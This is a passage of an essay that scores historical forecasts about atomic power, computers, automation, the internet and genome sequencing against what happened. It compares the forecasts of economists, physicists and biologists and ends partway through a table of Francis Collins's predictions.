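In 1954 Isard and the sociologist Vincent Whitney explained in *Population in Relation to Nuclear Energy Potentials* that the plants would be expensive because a reactor replaces only the boiler of a coal-fired station and costs more than the boiler. The station still needs its turbine and generator. They took their figures from Francis McCune of General Electric, who expected a large reactor plant to cost $243 per kilowatt of capacity and a similar coal plant $160. McCune still estimated that atomic power would be slightly cheaper, because he assumed that both plants would produce 80 percent of their maximum output over the year.

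American steam plants typically ran at about 50 percent. The table shows McCune's costs in mills per kilowatt-hour, along with the costs recalculated by spreading the same fixed charges over the lower output.

| | Reactor, 80% | Coal, 80% | Reactor, 50% | Coal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charges | 4.65 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Operation | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Fuel | 1.35 | 3.4 | 1.35 | 3.4 |
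| Total | 6.7 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

The reactor loses its advantage at 50 percent utilization. Isard and Whitney put the cost of atomic power at that level at 11 to 12 mills per kilowatt-hour, based on their own earlier calculations. That is higher than McCune's breakdown implies, and they did not mention that the cost of coal power would rise too. But they were right that idle time raises the cost of power more when the plant is expensive and its fuel is cheap.

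This mattered most for poor countries, which many people expected atomic power to transform. These countries had too few factories and appliances to use the output of a large plant, and they paid more to borrow. Isard and Whitney calculated that an interest rate three percentage points higher could add 2.5 mills per kilowatt-hour to the cost. They concluded that atomic power was unlikely to help greatly in supporting growing populations at rising living standards by 1975. They were right. In 1975 Argentina, India and Pakistan were the only developing countries with power reactors, and even in the United States atomic power supplied only about 9 percent of electricity.

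### A physicist's version of the argument

Physicists could do the same arithmetic. *Atomic Energy, a Source of Power or a Source of Trouble* is an unsigned, undated typescript of a talk, kept with Leo Szilard's papers at the University of California, San Diego. Szilard almost certainly wrote it. The speaker is a physicist who had testified to the Senate's atomic energy committee, as Szilard did in December 1945. He also quotes Enrico Fermi's definition of a miracle as anything with a probability below 10 percent. The talk probably dates from 1947 to 1949, because the speaker refers to John McCloy as president of the World Bank, a post McCloy held in those years.

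Szilard asked his audience to imagine that coal was free. Electricity from a steam plant would still cost about 4½ mills per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 9½ mills when coal cost $10 a ton, as it did in England. Free fuel would therefore leave nearly half the cost in England and, his figures imply, more than half at the American price of about $7 a ton. He concluded that atomic power would probably never compete with hydroelectric power where that was available.

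He was still optimistic. He expected coal to become more expensive as miners' wages rose, and he had "little doubt" that atomic power would eventually displace other fuels in American power stations. But his figure of 4½ mills was the cost of running a coal plant without paying for the coal. To use it as a guide to atomic power, he had to assume that a reactor would cost about as much as a boiler, an assumption that Isard and Whitney rejected.

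Szilard also thought that burning 20 tons of plutonium a year could produce as much electricity as the whole United States used before the war, and that this would obviously matter to the economy. Cost shares give a rough idea of how much. The output he described, 15 million kilowatts, comes to about 131 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Saving the full cost of coal at the English price, five mills per kilowatt-hour, would have been worth about $660 million a year, or roughly a quarter of one percent of America's 1947 GDP of about $250 billion.

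### What other scientists and officials expected

Other early forecasts by scientists were mostly about when atomic power could compete. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes several from a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian. In 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer told a radio audience that profitable atomic electricity should be possible "in the near future". At a meeting of manufacturers that year, a professor of nuclear physics expected atomic power to compete with coal in three to ten years. The president of DuPont agreed, while others on the panel said 15 to 25 years.

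The longer estimates were more accurate. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a General Electric reactor because it would produce cheaper power than coal. Even dating competitive atomic power to that announcement is generous, because the contract was based on expected costs and manufacturers lost heavily on the fixed-price plants they sold in those years. Atomic Insights rightly notes that promising to compete with coal is different from promising cheap power.

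In 1946 a group of scientists gave Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, an estimate of the cost of atomic power. The Spectator's *Power from the Atom* (1946) reported it as 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 cents for coal. According to TIME, the scientists assumed coal at $7 a ton and a 75,000-kilowatt plant costing $25 million, or about $333 per kilowatt. The forecast that atomic power would soon pay its way was the Spectator's own, and it assumed that coal prices would keep rising and reactor costs would fall.

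The most notorious forecast came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who said in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Marvel and May, in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, cite it as a spectacular failure. Strauss was a former investment banker, so his forecast is not evidence about how physicists reason. Taken literally, it is also a forecast about how electricity would be billed. If nearly all of a power system's costs are fixed, charging a flat fee can make sense even when the fee is high.

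Official forecasts of how many reactors utilities would build were also far too high:

- In 1956 a panel advising Congress expected that American atomic capacity might reach 135 million kilowatts (135 gigawatts) by 1980, according to TIME's *The Nuclear Revolution*. The actual figure was about 52 gigawatts.
- In 1962 the AEC projected 734 gigawatts by 2000, as Weinberg (1990), in *Energy in Retrospect*, recalls.
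- In 1974 the AEC projected a thousand reactors of one gigawatt each by the end of the century, according to The New York Review of Books.
- Marvel and May cite a projection of 1,200 gigawatts by 2000, when the country actually had 98. They attribute it to the Energy Information Administration, which was founded only in 1977, but it is close to the AEC's figure from 1974.

Part of the error came from overestimating demand. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, writes that he and many others in the early 1970s assumed the ratio of energy use to national output was constant, as it had been since 1945, and forgot that it had fallen between 1920 and 1940. It fell again after the oil embargo of 1973, and the United States used no more energy in 1986 than in 1973.

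Economists made similar mistakes. Tybout thought American energy use would most plausibly grow 3 percent a year, reaching 41 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2000. It reached about 29 trillion. He also adopted the 1956 panel's forecast that 44 percent of new generating capacity would be atomic in 1975 and 63 percent in 1980. He did correct the AEC on one point. It had projected, without explanation, that the cost of conventional power would rise. Tybout assumed the cost would stay flat, because more efficient plants would probably offset higher fuel costs.

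Schurr erred in the other direction. In the introduction to his next book, excerpted in Resources' *The Hazardous Crystal Ball*, he considered atomic power unlikely to be economic on any large scale in the United States by 1975. By the end of 1976, American utilities had completed 60 reactors totaling 43 gigawatts. This doesn't show that they were economic, since governments had other reasons to promote them, including military concerns and national prestige (Damian, *Sustainable Development*, 1994). Isard and Whitney had predicted in 1954 that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably go ahead with atomic power whether or not the costs justified it.

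### Method or luck

None of these economists foresaw how expensive reactors would become. According to The New York Review of Books, a one-gigawatt reactor cost $900 million by the end of 1977, four times as much as in 1972, mainly because of additional safety systems and changes to correct defects found in operation. After adjusting for general inflation, this price of $900 per kilowatt was roughly 60 percent higher than McCune had expected, and costs kept rising.

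The economists had at least identified construction cost as the number that mattered most. On McCune's figures, doubling the fixed charges would raise the cost of atomic power by about 70 percent, while free fuel would lower it by only 20 percent. But Isard and Whitney took their estimate of construction cost from a manufacturer with reactors to sell, so it could still be wrong.

Rising costs made a small effect even smaller, so the error favoured the economists' conclusion. But the effect would still have been small if reactors had cost half as much to build as McCune expected. Atomic power would then have cost about 4.4 mills, over a third less than coal power. If electricity made up 2 percent of national income and every power station used a reactor, income would have risen by about 0.7 percent. The true gain would have been lower, because reactors don't reduce the cost of power lines.

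The industry's own figures also show small savings. Atomic Insights quotes a survey in which 24 utilities reported that their reactors had saved customers more than $750 million in 1974, just after oil prices soared. That was about 0.05% of American GDP.

The assumption of fixed uses was riskier, and would have failed badly for electricity itself. Tybout notes that Americans used eight times as much electric power in 1950 as in 1920, partly because electric motors had replaced the steam engines that drove factory machines through shafts and pulleys. A forecaster who judged electricity by what people had spent on lighting would have missed most of its effect. Isard and Whitney knew of this risk. They compared atomic energy with the car, whose wider consequences nobody had predicted, and admitted that new materials and processes might overturn their conclusions.

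The assumption held for atomic power, and there were good engineering reasons to expect it to. A reactor needs a minimum amount of fuel and, in most cases, several feet of concrete to shield people from radiation, which rules out cars and family homes. Marschak and Schurr found that heating whole districts from a reactor would pay only in cities with long winters and around 10,000 people per square mile. Tybout reports that the reactor in the Navy's first atomic submarine cost about seven times as much as an oil-fired engine of the same power. That left electricity, which people already bought and which is the same product however it is generated. The economists' method worked largely because physicists and engineers had already shown how few other uses a reactor could have.

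## Forecasting use and economic effect: computers and the internet

The effects of atomic power were easier to forecast because reactors had few uses besides making electricity. Computers and the internet had many more uses, and two assumptions about them caused forecasters much more trouble.

The fixed-use assumption, that a cheaper or faster tool will do today's work and little else, leads forecasters to underestimate demand. The short-lag assumption is that economic effects follow soon after an invention, and it leads forecasters to expect those effects too early.

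### How many computers a country needs

If a country employs 3,000 people to do scientific calculations by hand, and one electronic computer can replace 1,000 of them, three computers are enough as long as people don't find new things to calculate.

Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and expert in numerical methods, thought Britain would need only a few computers. According to LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, he noted in 1950 that the country had computers in Cambridge, in Manchester and at the National Physical Laboratory, and added, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all." Vivian Bowden, who was trying to sell computers for the manufacturer Ferranti at the time, recalled twenty years later that Hartree had told him three computers would be enough, and that nobody else would need one or be able to afford it.

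Hartree thought computers were important. The Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2009) quotes a 1946 newspaper interview in which he said that nobody could conceive how they would affect civilisation, because they made one field of human activity a thousand times faster. He expected them to help with economic, medical and social questions. That year he also supported a grant for the Manchester computer. The physicist Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and head of the National Physical Laboratory, opposed it because he thought his laboratory's machine could serve the whole country. Hartree later helped the catering company Lyons, which built the first computer for business use. He seems to have underestimated how many organisations would be able to pay for a computer more than he underestimated what computers could do.

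A similar American story concerns Howard Aiken, who designed an early computer at Harvard. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents confirming that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough, but he was talking about one special kind of use. People who repeated the remark turned his narrow estimate into a general forecast, as also happened with the remark about five computers attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson.

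American organisations had installed about 5,000 computers by 1960. As the cost of calculation fell, people used computers for tasks that a physicist in 1950 would not have counted as calculation, such as reserving airline seats, writing letters and storing photographs.

### Wiener's depression

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made the opposite mistake by expecting automatic factories too soon. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* reproduces his 1949 warning to the head of the American car workers' union. In it, he foresaw car assembly lines without employees and guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years.

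In a passage from his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* that Rough Type reproduces, Norbert Wiener calls the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. He reasoned that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the conditions of slaves, so unemployment would become bad enough to make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". According to a press report from the same year, which Afflictor reprints, he also thought wise use of the machines could give people more leisure, and he expected a war with Russia to bring in automatic factories within five years.

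No such war came, so nobody can score that last forecast. The twenty years in his letter ended in 1969, when American unemployment averaged 3.5 percent, compared with about 25 percent in 1933. In the mid-1960s Wiener still wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". *Automation*, an article in the journal *Left and Right*, called him an amateur social scientist and said the decade of ruin he had predicted was at least 17 years late.

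Some professional economists also made this error. Robert Heilbroner warned that machines would gradually make human labour redundant, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

Wiener was wrong about how soon factories could do without people, and he also generalised from a single job to the whole economy. A worker who does exactly what a machine does may have to accept less pay or leave. But the machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers can buy more of it or spend the savings on something else that takes labour to produce.

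The sociologist Daniel Bell argued in The New York Review of Books in 1965 that if machines were replacing workers across the economy, output per worker would be rising unusually fast. It was growing at about its long-term rate of 2.5 percent a year. Bell also cited a government survey of ten federal agencies, where new data-processing machines affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 of them, and 2 percent of those displaced, or about 32 people, lost their jobs.

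### Simon's two kinds of forecast

Herbert Simon's record is a good test of whether working in several fields helps a forecaster. He trained in political science, taught economics and management, wrote about the economics of atomic power, and from the mid-1950s worked with Allen Newell on some of the first artificial intelligence programs. He won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics.

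In 1957 Simon gave a lecture, written with Newell, that made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. A computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon based the predictions on the speed of recent research and on a handful of programs, including one of his own that found proofs in logic, though he admitted that there were still very few examples.

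The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. No program had proved an important new theorem by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score with much confidence.

The mathematician Richard Bellman complained at once. *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) reports that he thought the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon never agreed. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

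Simon's economic forecasts were much more moderate. In a 1960 essay he predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to do every human job in an organisation. But he argued that the jobs they actually did would depend on comparative advantage, meaning what people and machines each did best relative to their other abilities. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms would use them for arithmetic. The share of bookkeepers among employees would fall, and the share of stenographers would rise.

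*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) finds that Simon's 1960 essay holds up remarkably well. Simon expected people to move from routine work into maintenance, design, management and personal services, as many did. He also expected machines to match human problem-solving before they matched human eyes, hands and legs, although he thought problem-solving would take only a decade.

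His 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* added an argument about wages, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out. Simon imagined an economy with one product, whose price is 1. Competition makes the price equal to the cost of production:

wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Here w is the wage, a is the labour needed for each unit, b is the capital needed, and r is the interest rate. If a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and r is 5 percent, the wage is 1.16. An invention that cuts a to 0.4 raises the wage to 1.45, because the same payment to labour is spread over fewer hours.

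Wages can fall only if the new method needs more capital and so makes capital scarce. If b rises to 0.5 in the same example, the wage is still 1.19 at 5 percent interest but drops to 1.13 at 10 percent. Simon thought such a rise in interest rates unlikely. Commenting on Digitopoly's article, the economist Ben Moll pointed to his work with colleagues, in which the result does not hold because savers do not supply unlimited capital at a constant rate. The model also treats all workers as identical, so it cannot show whether bookkeepers lose while programmers gain.

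Simon was right about employment for at least a generation, but he overestimated income growth. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he projected an average income of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) identifies these as family incomes in 1966 dollars and quotes Heilbroner's objection that Simon was assuming growth of three percent a year. Heilbroner feared that people would run out of things to buy. Average family income in 2006 was about $12,000 to $14,000 in 1966 dollars, about half of what Simon expected.

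Working in two fields did let Simon separate two questions that Wiener had treated as one, what computers would be able to do and how they would affect employment. Bell noted that Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. But knowing economics didn't make Simon more cautious about what computers would do, and the dates he predicted were among the most optimistic of the time. The success of his employment forecast is also weaker evidence for his argument than it looks. He argued that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do everything. For decades machines could not, so steady employment in 1985 tested his argument only in the easier case, where people still had work that machines couldn't do.

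### Solow's paradox and the electric motor

By the 1980s computers were common in American offices, but productivity was growing more slowly than before. Output per hour rose by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. In a July 1987 book review quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

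Solow was describing the present, but readers often took his remark as a forecast that computers would never matter much. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed economists' explanations for the paradox. One was that computers were still a small part of the economy. If 1 percent of national income comes from computers and their stock grows by 25 percent a year, they add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Another was that statisticians measure output badly in services such as banking, where many computers were used.

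A third explanation, which the economic historian Paul David offered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), was that the effects took time. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly during the 1920s.

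David attributed the delay to how factories used the motors. At first, owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. But few wanted to tear down a multi-storey factory that was still profitable, so the change had to wait for old buildings to wear out and for engineers to learn how to design new ones.

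David's comparison suggested that computers might still raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. He gave no date and warned against taking the parallel too literally. American productivity growth picked up between 1995 and 2004, which was consistent with his suggestion. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s to making and using information technology.

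This counts in David's favour, but the test is loose. The speed-up began about 44 years after the first commercial computers and 24 years after the first microprocessor, so someone could make the lag match electricity's by choosing the starting point. A forecast that allows any length of delay can also never be proved wrong. The mechanism is the useful part of David's argument, because an observer can check whether firms are reorganising their work around a new tool or only adding it to the old arrangement.

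### Early forecasts of the internet

In 1968, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published *The Computer as a Communication Device*, one of the best early descriptions of the internet. The first computers joined its predecessor, the ARPANET, a year later. Licklider and Taylor predicted online communities based on shared interests rather than location, and programs that would handle routine messages and errands for each user. They also asked whether access would be a privilege or a right, and feared that it could widen differences between people if only a few had it.

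Licklider and Taylor avoided the fixed-use assumption by treating a network as a way for people to communicate, when most people then saw it as a way to share expensive computers for calculation. Their training may have helped, since both had studied psychology before they worked in computing. Both had also run the US defence department office that paid for the ARPANET, so they were partly describing their own plans. They expected the change too soon, predicting that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face, but most Americans had no internet access until around 2000.

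Two sceptics of 1995 also knew networks well. Robert Metcalfe, an electrical engineer, had co-invented Ethernet, the standard method of connecting computers within a building. In a magazine column that December, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". One reason was that he thought users' flat monthly fees could not pay for the capacity that growing traffic would need. He also worried about security and unreliable equipment.

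These were real problems, and large service providers did suffer long failures in 1996. But the network kept growing because investors were willing to pay for new cables long before they earned a profit. Much like General Groves with the Soviet bomb, Metcalfe identified the obstacles correctly but underestimated how much money and effort people would spend on overcoming them. His forecast was easy to score. In 1997 he admitted that he was wrong, blended a copy of the column with some liquid, and ate it in front of a conference audience.

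The astronomer Clifford Stoll had become famous for tracking down a hacker who broke into his laboratory's computers. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, he denied that online databases would replace newspapers or that networks would change how governments work. He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet. Stoll reported what he had seen: searching for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar took him fifteen minutes, shops had no safe way to take payment online, and his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the internet did in a month.

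All of this was probably fair in 1995, but Stoll assumed that faults many companies were trying to fix would be permanent. Amazon began selling books five months later, and in 2010 Stoll called his article a howler. But online shopping spread more slowly than its promoters had expected, reaching only about 2.4 percent of American retail sales in 2005 and about 16 percent in 2024.

### Krugman's fax machine

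The best-known economic forecast of the internet is by Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel prize for work on international trade. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, Krugman (1998) started from Herman Kahn's 1967 list of innovations that Kahn thought very likely by 2000. Krugman counted only about a third as having happened, whereas Albright's panel of experts counted 45 percent. He concluded that people usually expect too much of technology.

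He gave two reasons to expect little of computers. The first was that their usefulness had not grown in proportion to their computing power. Word processors, for example, had barely improved since the late 1980s. The second was that information technology employed no more than 3 or 4 percent of American workers, so rapid progress there could do little for the whole economy. Robert Gordon made a similar case two years later.

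In a now-famous list of predictions at the end, Krugman expected the internet's growth to slow drastically once people noticed the flaw in Metcalfe's law, which was that "most people have nothing to say to each other". He also predicted that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

Metcalfe's law concerns the number of possible connections in a network, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n users. Ten users have 45 possible connections and twenty have 190. Enthusiasts concluded that a network's value grows with the square of its size. Krugman was right to doubt this, because most pairs of users will never want to talk. In 2006 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and two colleagues proposed that value grows more like n log n. Under that rule, growing from one million to two million users makes a network about 2.1 times as valuable, compared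 with four times under Metcalfe's law.

But even under the weaker rule, a larger network is worth more to each user, so the flaw is no reason for growth to stop. A person needs only a few friends online to find email useful. Krugman also made the fixed-use assumption, because he thought of the internet mainly as a way for individuals to talk, while people also use it to search, shop, watch films and run businesses. The number of users worldwide rose from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005.

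Krugman's explanations have varied. In 2013 he told Business Insider (*Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*) that it was a playful piece for the *New York Times Magazine*'s anniversary, written as if from 2098, and that he claimed no special expertise in technology. Snopes found that the anniversary article dated from 1996 and did not mention the fax machine. Krugman then said he had confused the two articles, had probably written the 1998 one quickly and had been trying to provoke. He admitted that he "got it wrong".

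A lack of technical expertise cannot explain the whole list, because several of the other predictions were about economics. He said that productivity growth would fall sharply in 1998 and that inflation would probably exceed 3 percent in 1999. Productivity grew by about 3 percent in 1998, and inflation in 1999 was 2.2 percent. His forecast of a raw-material shortage within twenty years did better, since oil and food prices soared in 2007 and 2008. The economist Joshua Gans scores the list in Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* and finds the two predictions about computing and the internet the worst. Gans then asks whether economists are any worse at forecasting technology than other people, and Metcalfe's and Stoll's forecasts suggest that they may not be.

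### Does productivity bear Krugman out?

BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet*, from 2021, concedes that Krugman was wrong about how much people have to say but defends his comparison of the internet with the fax machine. It quotes Skanda Amarnath, an economic researcher, who pointed out that productivity growth had been much weaker in the internet age. He argued that online shops and media had mostly taken business from older ones. The article also says Krugman was arguing against predictions like that of the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who forecast an endless boom in 1998. The United States was in recession by March 2001.

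The defence is weak for 2005, the date Krugman himself chose, which came just after the productivity revival. Output per hour had grown for nine years at about twice its 1973–1995 rate, the fastest growth in three decades, and was about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Some of that gain came from making better chips, and nobody has cleanly separated the internet's share.

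The defence looks better for the slow years after 2004, because the internet plainly did not bring the permanent acceleration that many people had promised. But slow growth doesn't show that the internet contributed little, because growth might have been even slower without it. There is also no measurement of what the fax machine contributed.

GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from free services. In 2006, Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow estimated this gain from the time people spent online. Americans devoted about 0.2 percent of their spending to internet access in 2004, but spent around 10 percent of their leisure time online. A forecaster who measured the internet's value by its share of spending would have put it very low. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated that the internet could be worth around 2 percent of full income, which includes the value of leisure, or several thousand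 dollars a year to each user.

Later experiments asked people how much money they would need to give up a service. In a 2019 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median answer was about $17,500 a year for search engines and $8,400 for email. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Adding them together would also be a mistake, since someone who lost email could still send messages in other ways.

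The uncounted benefits are still too small to explain the slowdown. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that if productivity had kept growing after 2004 at the previous decade's rate, the American economy would have produced nearly $3 trillion a year more by the mid-2010s. The largest estimate he found of the uncounted benefits of the internet and related technologies was less than a third of that. The internet may therefore have been worth far more to its users than the fax machine, but Krugman's defenders are right that it did not keep productivity growing quickly.

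## Reasoning from mechanism to benefit: biologists on genomics

Krugman and Stoll misjudged an internet that already worked. Biologists who proposed reading the human genome had more to forecast, because no machine could yet do it at a reasonable cost and they were promising better medicine. Many of them relied on the mechanism-to-benefit prior, the assumption that a treatment will follow fairly soon once scientists know what causes a disease.

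Finding the genetic cause of a disease sometimes leads to a treatment. In one kind of leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces and form a gene whose protein drives the cancer. Chemists designed a drug, imatinib, to block that protein, and American doctors have prescribed it since 2001. In 2003 French researchers found that mutations in a gene called PCSK9 raised cholesterol in some families, and drugs that block the gene's protein reached the market twelve years later.

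But the assumption leaves out several steps. After finding a faulty gene, researchers have to work out how it causes disease and identify a target, a molecule that a drug could act on. Chemists have to make a drug that reaches the target without doing much harm. Doctors then have to test it on patients, which takes years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Even when a drug does, patients benefit only if doctors prescribe it and somebody pays for it.

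Cystic fibrosis shows how long it can take to get from a gene to a treatment. The geneticist Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI, the US genome research institute, from 1993 to 2008, helped find the gene in 1989. Collins (1999), in the lecture *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, mentioned sodium phenylbutyrate, a promising drug for the disease that was then in trials. It never became a standard treatment. A drug combination that helps about 90 percent of patients arrived in 2019, thirty years after the gene was found. Collins dated his predictions even though his lecture included a chart of the steps from gene to therapy, with a warning that new therapies would generally need many more years of research.

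### Fifteen years and three billion dollars

A human genome has about three billion base pairs, the chemical units of DNA. When a small group of scientists proposed in 1985 to read them all by 2005, reading each one cost about $10, or $30 billion for the whole genome. Shendure, Church and others (2004) recall in a review that many biologists thought this far too expensive and saw the project as diverting money from ordinary research. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian write in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that many scientists also called the project technologically impractical.

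Some early supporters made the opposite mistake and underestimated the cost. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* puts the first estimate at about $100 million over ten to twenty years. In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 and announced an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, two years early and for slightly less than $3 billion. About 8 percent of the genome was still missing, and researchers did not fill those gaps until 2022.

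The panel's forecast was very accurate, but it was also a plan, and the project's managers could fit the work to the budget. They spent the early years mapping the genome and improving the machines, and put off most of the sequencing until it was cheaper. Shendure estimates that most of the sequencing cost about $300 million, a hundredth of what the 1985 price implied. The sceptics had treated that price as fixed. The project's success does not show whether they were right to worry about other research, because that was a judgement about priorities.

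### More genes than a worm

Biologists were much less accurate about what the sequence would contain. Ledbetter and Utz, in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, describe a contest that began at a scientific meeting in May 2000. More than 460 people bet on how many human genes code for proteins. The mean bet was 61,170, according to UCT News' *Gene fever sweeping the world* (2003). The count in 2003 was 24,847, and the present estimate is about 20,000.

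Ewan Birney, who organised the contest, recalls the simple argument that people must need many more genes than a tiny roundworm, which has about 20,000. John Quackenbush, a geneticist, bet on 118,253 but said the figure was sure to be wrong.

The better guesses came from people who had looked at different evidence. Hugues Roest Crollius compared human DNA with that of a pufferfish, counted about 100,000 matching stretches, and divided by the number of matches in a typical known gene. His range started at about 27,000 genes. Birney initially thought Roest Crollius was mad. The winner, Lee Rowen, bet on 25,947, partly because she had noticed that some genes were enormous, leaving room for fewer. She also realised that complexity could come from the way cells cut and rejoin a gene's instructions to make several proteins. If one gene can do several jobs, finding a faulty one gives researchers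 less information about what a drug should do.

### Two trends that failed

According to NHGRI, the cost of reading a genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $13.8 million in October 2005, or about 38 percent a year. A forecaster who extended that trend for ten years would have predicted about $122,000 for October 2015. The actual cost was $1,245, so the forecast would have been 98 times too high. Costs had already fallen below $122,000 by the middle of 2009. A forecaster who used Moore's law would have been even further off, predicting about $431,000.

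The trend broke because the centres changed machines. Schloss (2010), in slides for NHGRI, compares the old and new kinds. A 2003 machine read 96 pieces of DNA at a time and would have needed 26 years to read one genome six times, the repetition needed for accuracy. A 2007 machine read very large numbers of pieces at once on a surface and could read a genome thirty times in about a year and a half. Schloss's 2007 figure counts both copies of each chromosome rather than one, which doubles the work.

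But the new trend did not last either. Between January 2008 and October 2011, the cost fell by about 80 percent a year. Extending that rate for four years gives a cost of $13 per genome in October 2015, about 1/95 of the actual cost. By May 2022 the cost was $562, about a tenth of what the pre-2005 trend would have given. Over twenty years, the cost of sequencing looks more like a large drop followed by slow progress than a new, faster exponential decline. The size of the drop is uncertain because NHGRI calculated these costs from the price of raw sequence, and its centres sequenced few whole human genomes before 2009.

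Rob Carlson, a physicist by training, published exponential trends for reading and writing DNA in 2003. In *DNA synthesis cost data*, Carlson (2022) recalls that a reviewer knew of no data showing that sequencing was improving exponentially, and that the physicist Freeman Dyson was also sceptical. Carlson was right that progress was fast, but his later figures show that a steady rate would have predicted it poorly. One person could read 62,400 bases a day in 1994, 576,000 in 1999 and 17 billion in 2010. At the 1990s growth rate, the 2010 figure would have been only about 77 million.

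Writing DNA improved much more slowly than reading it. From 2003 to 2010 the price of reading a base fell nearly 16,000-fold, while the price of making a synthetic gene fell from $4 to 35 cents a base. Carlson attributes the difference to demand. A better chip needs more transistors, but a company that has designed a useful piece of DNA needs only one copy, because cells can reproduce it.

People who knew the machines in development made the best forecasts of the cost of reading genomes. The National Research Council's *What Will It Take to Sequence an Individual's Genome for Under $1,000* (2006) reports that NHGRI was spending $25 million a year on grants, with targets of $100,000 per genome within five years and $1,000 within ten. Ronald Davis, a Stanford biochemist, thought the $1,000 target was technically feasible. Robert Waterston, who had worked on the first human genome, said, "It's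 going to be done," and pointed to a machine that Solexa planned to release the next year. The cost per genome was $70,333 in October 2009 and had come close to $1,000 by 2015. Shendure had been more careful in 2004, writing that the exponential trend was "by no means guaranteed" and that the existing method might need radical changes.

### John's appointment in 2010

In his 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests and learns that his risk is six times the usual level for lung cancer, four times for colon cancer and two and a half times for coronary disease. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, and John gives up smoking.

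Some of the genes in the example were hypothetical, and most real variants that affect common diseases have far smaller effects. Around 2000, Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. Researchers have since linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes, and for many of these nobody knows which gene is responsible.

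In 2000, Collins also made six predictions for 2010. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) judged that all six had come true, with caveats, but called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and said the project had not directly affected most people's health care. Both judgments can be right, because he had predicted that tests and interventions would be "available" rather than that people would be healthier. He had also predicted that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, which was very likely to come true.

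The table includes three predictions from that list and others that Collins made at about the same time. Many of the outcomes come from GEN, a biotechnology magazine that in 2021 asked experts to review his forecasts.

| Collins's forecast | Target year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Met |
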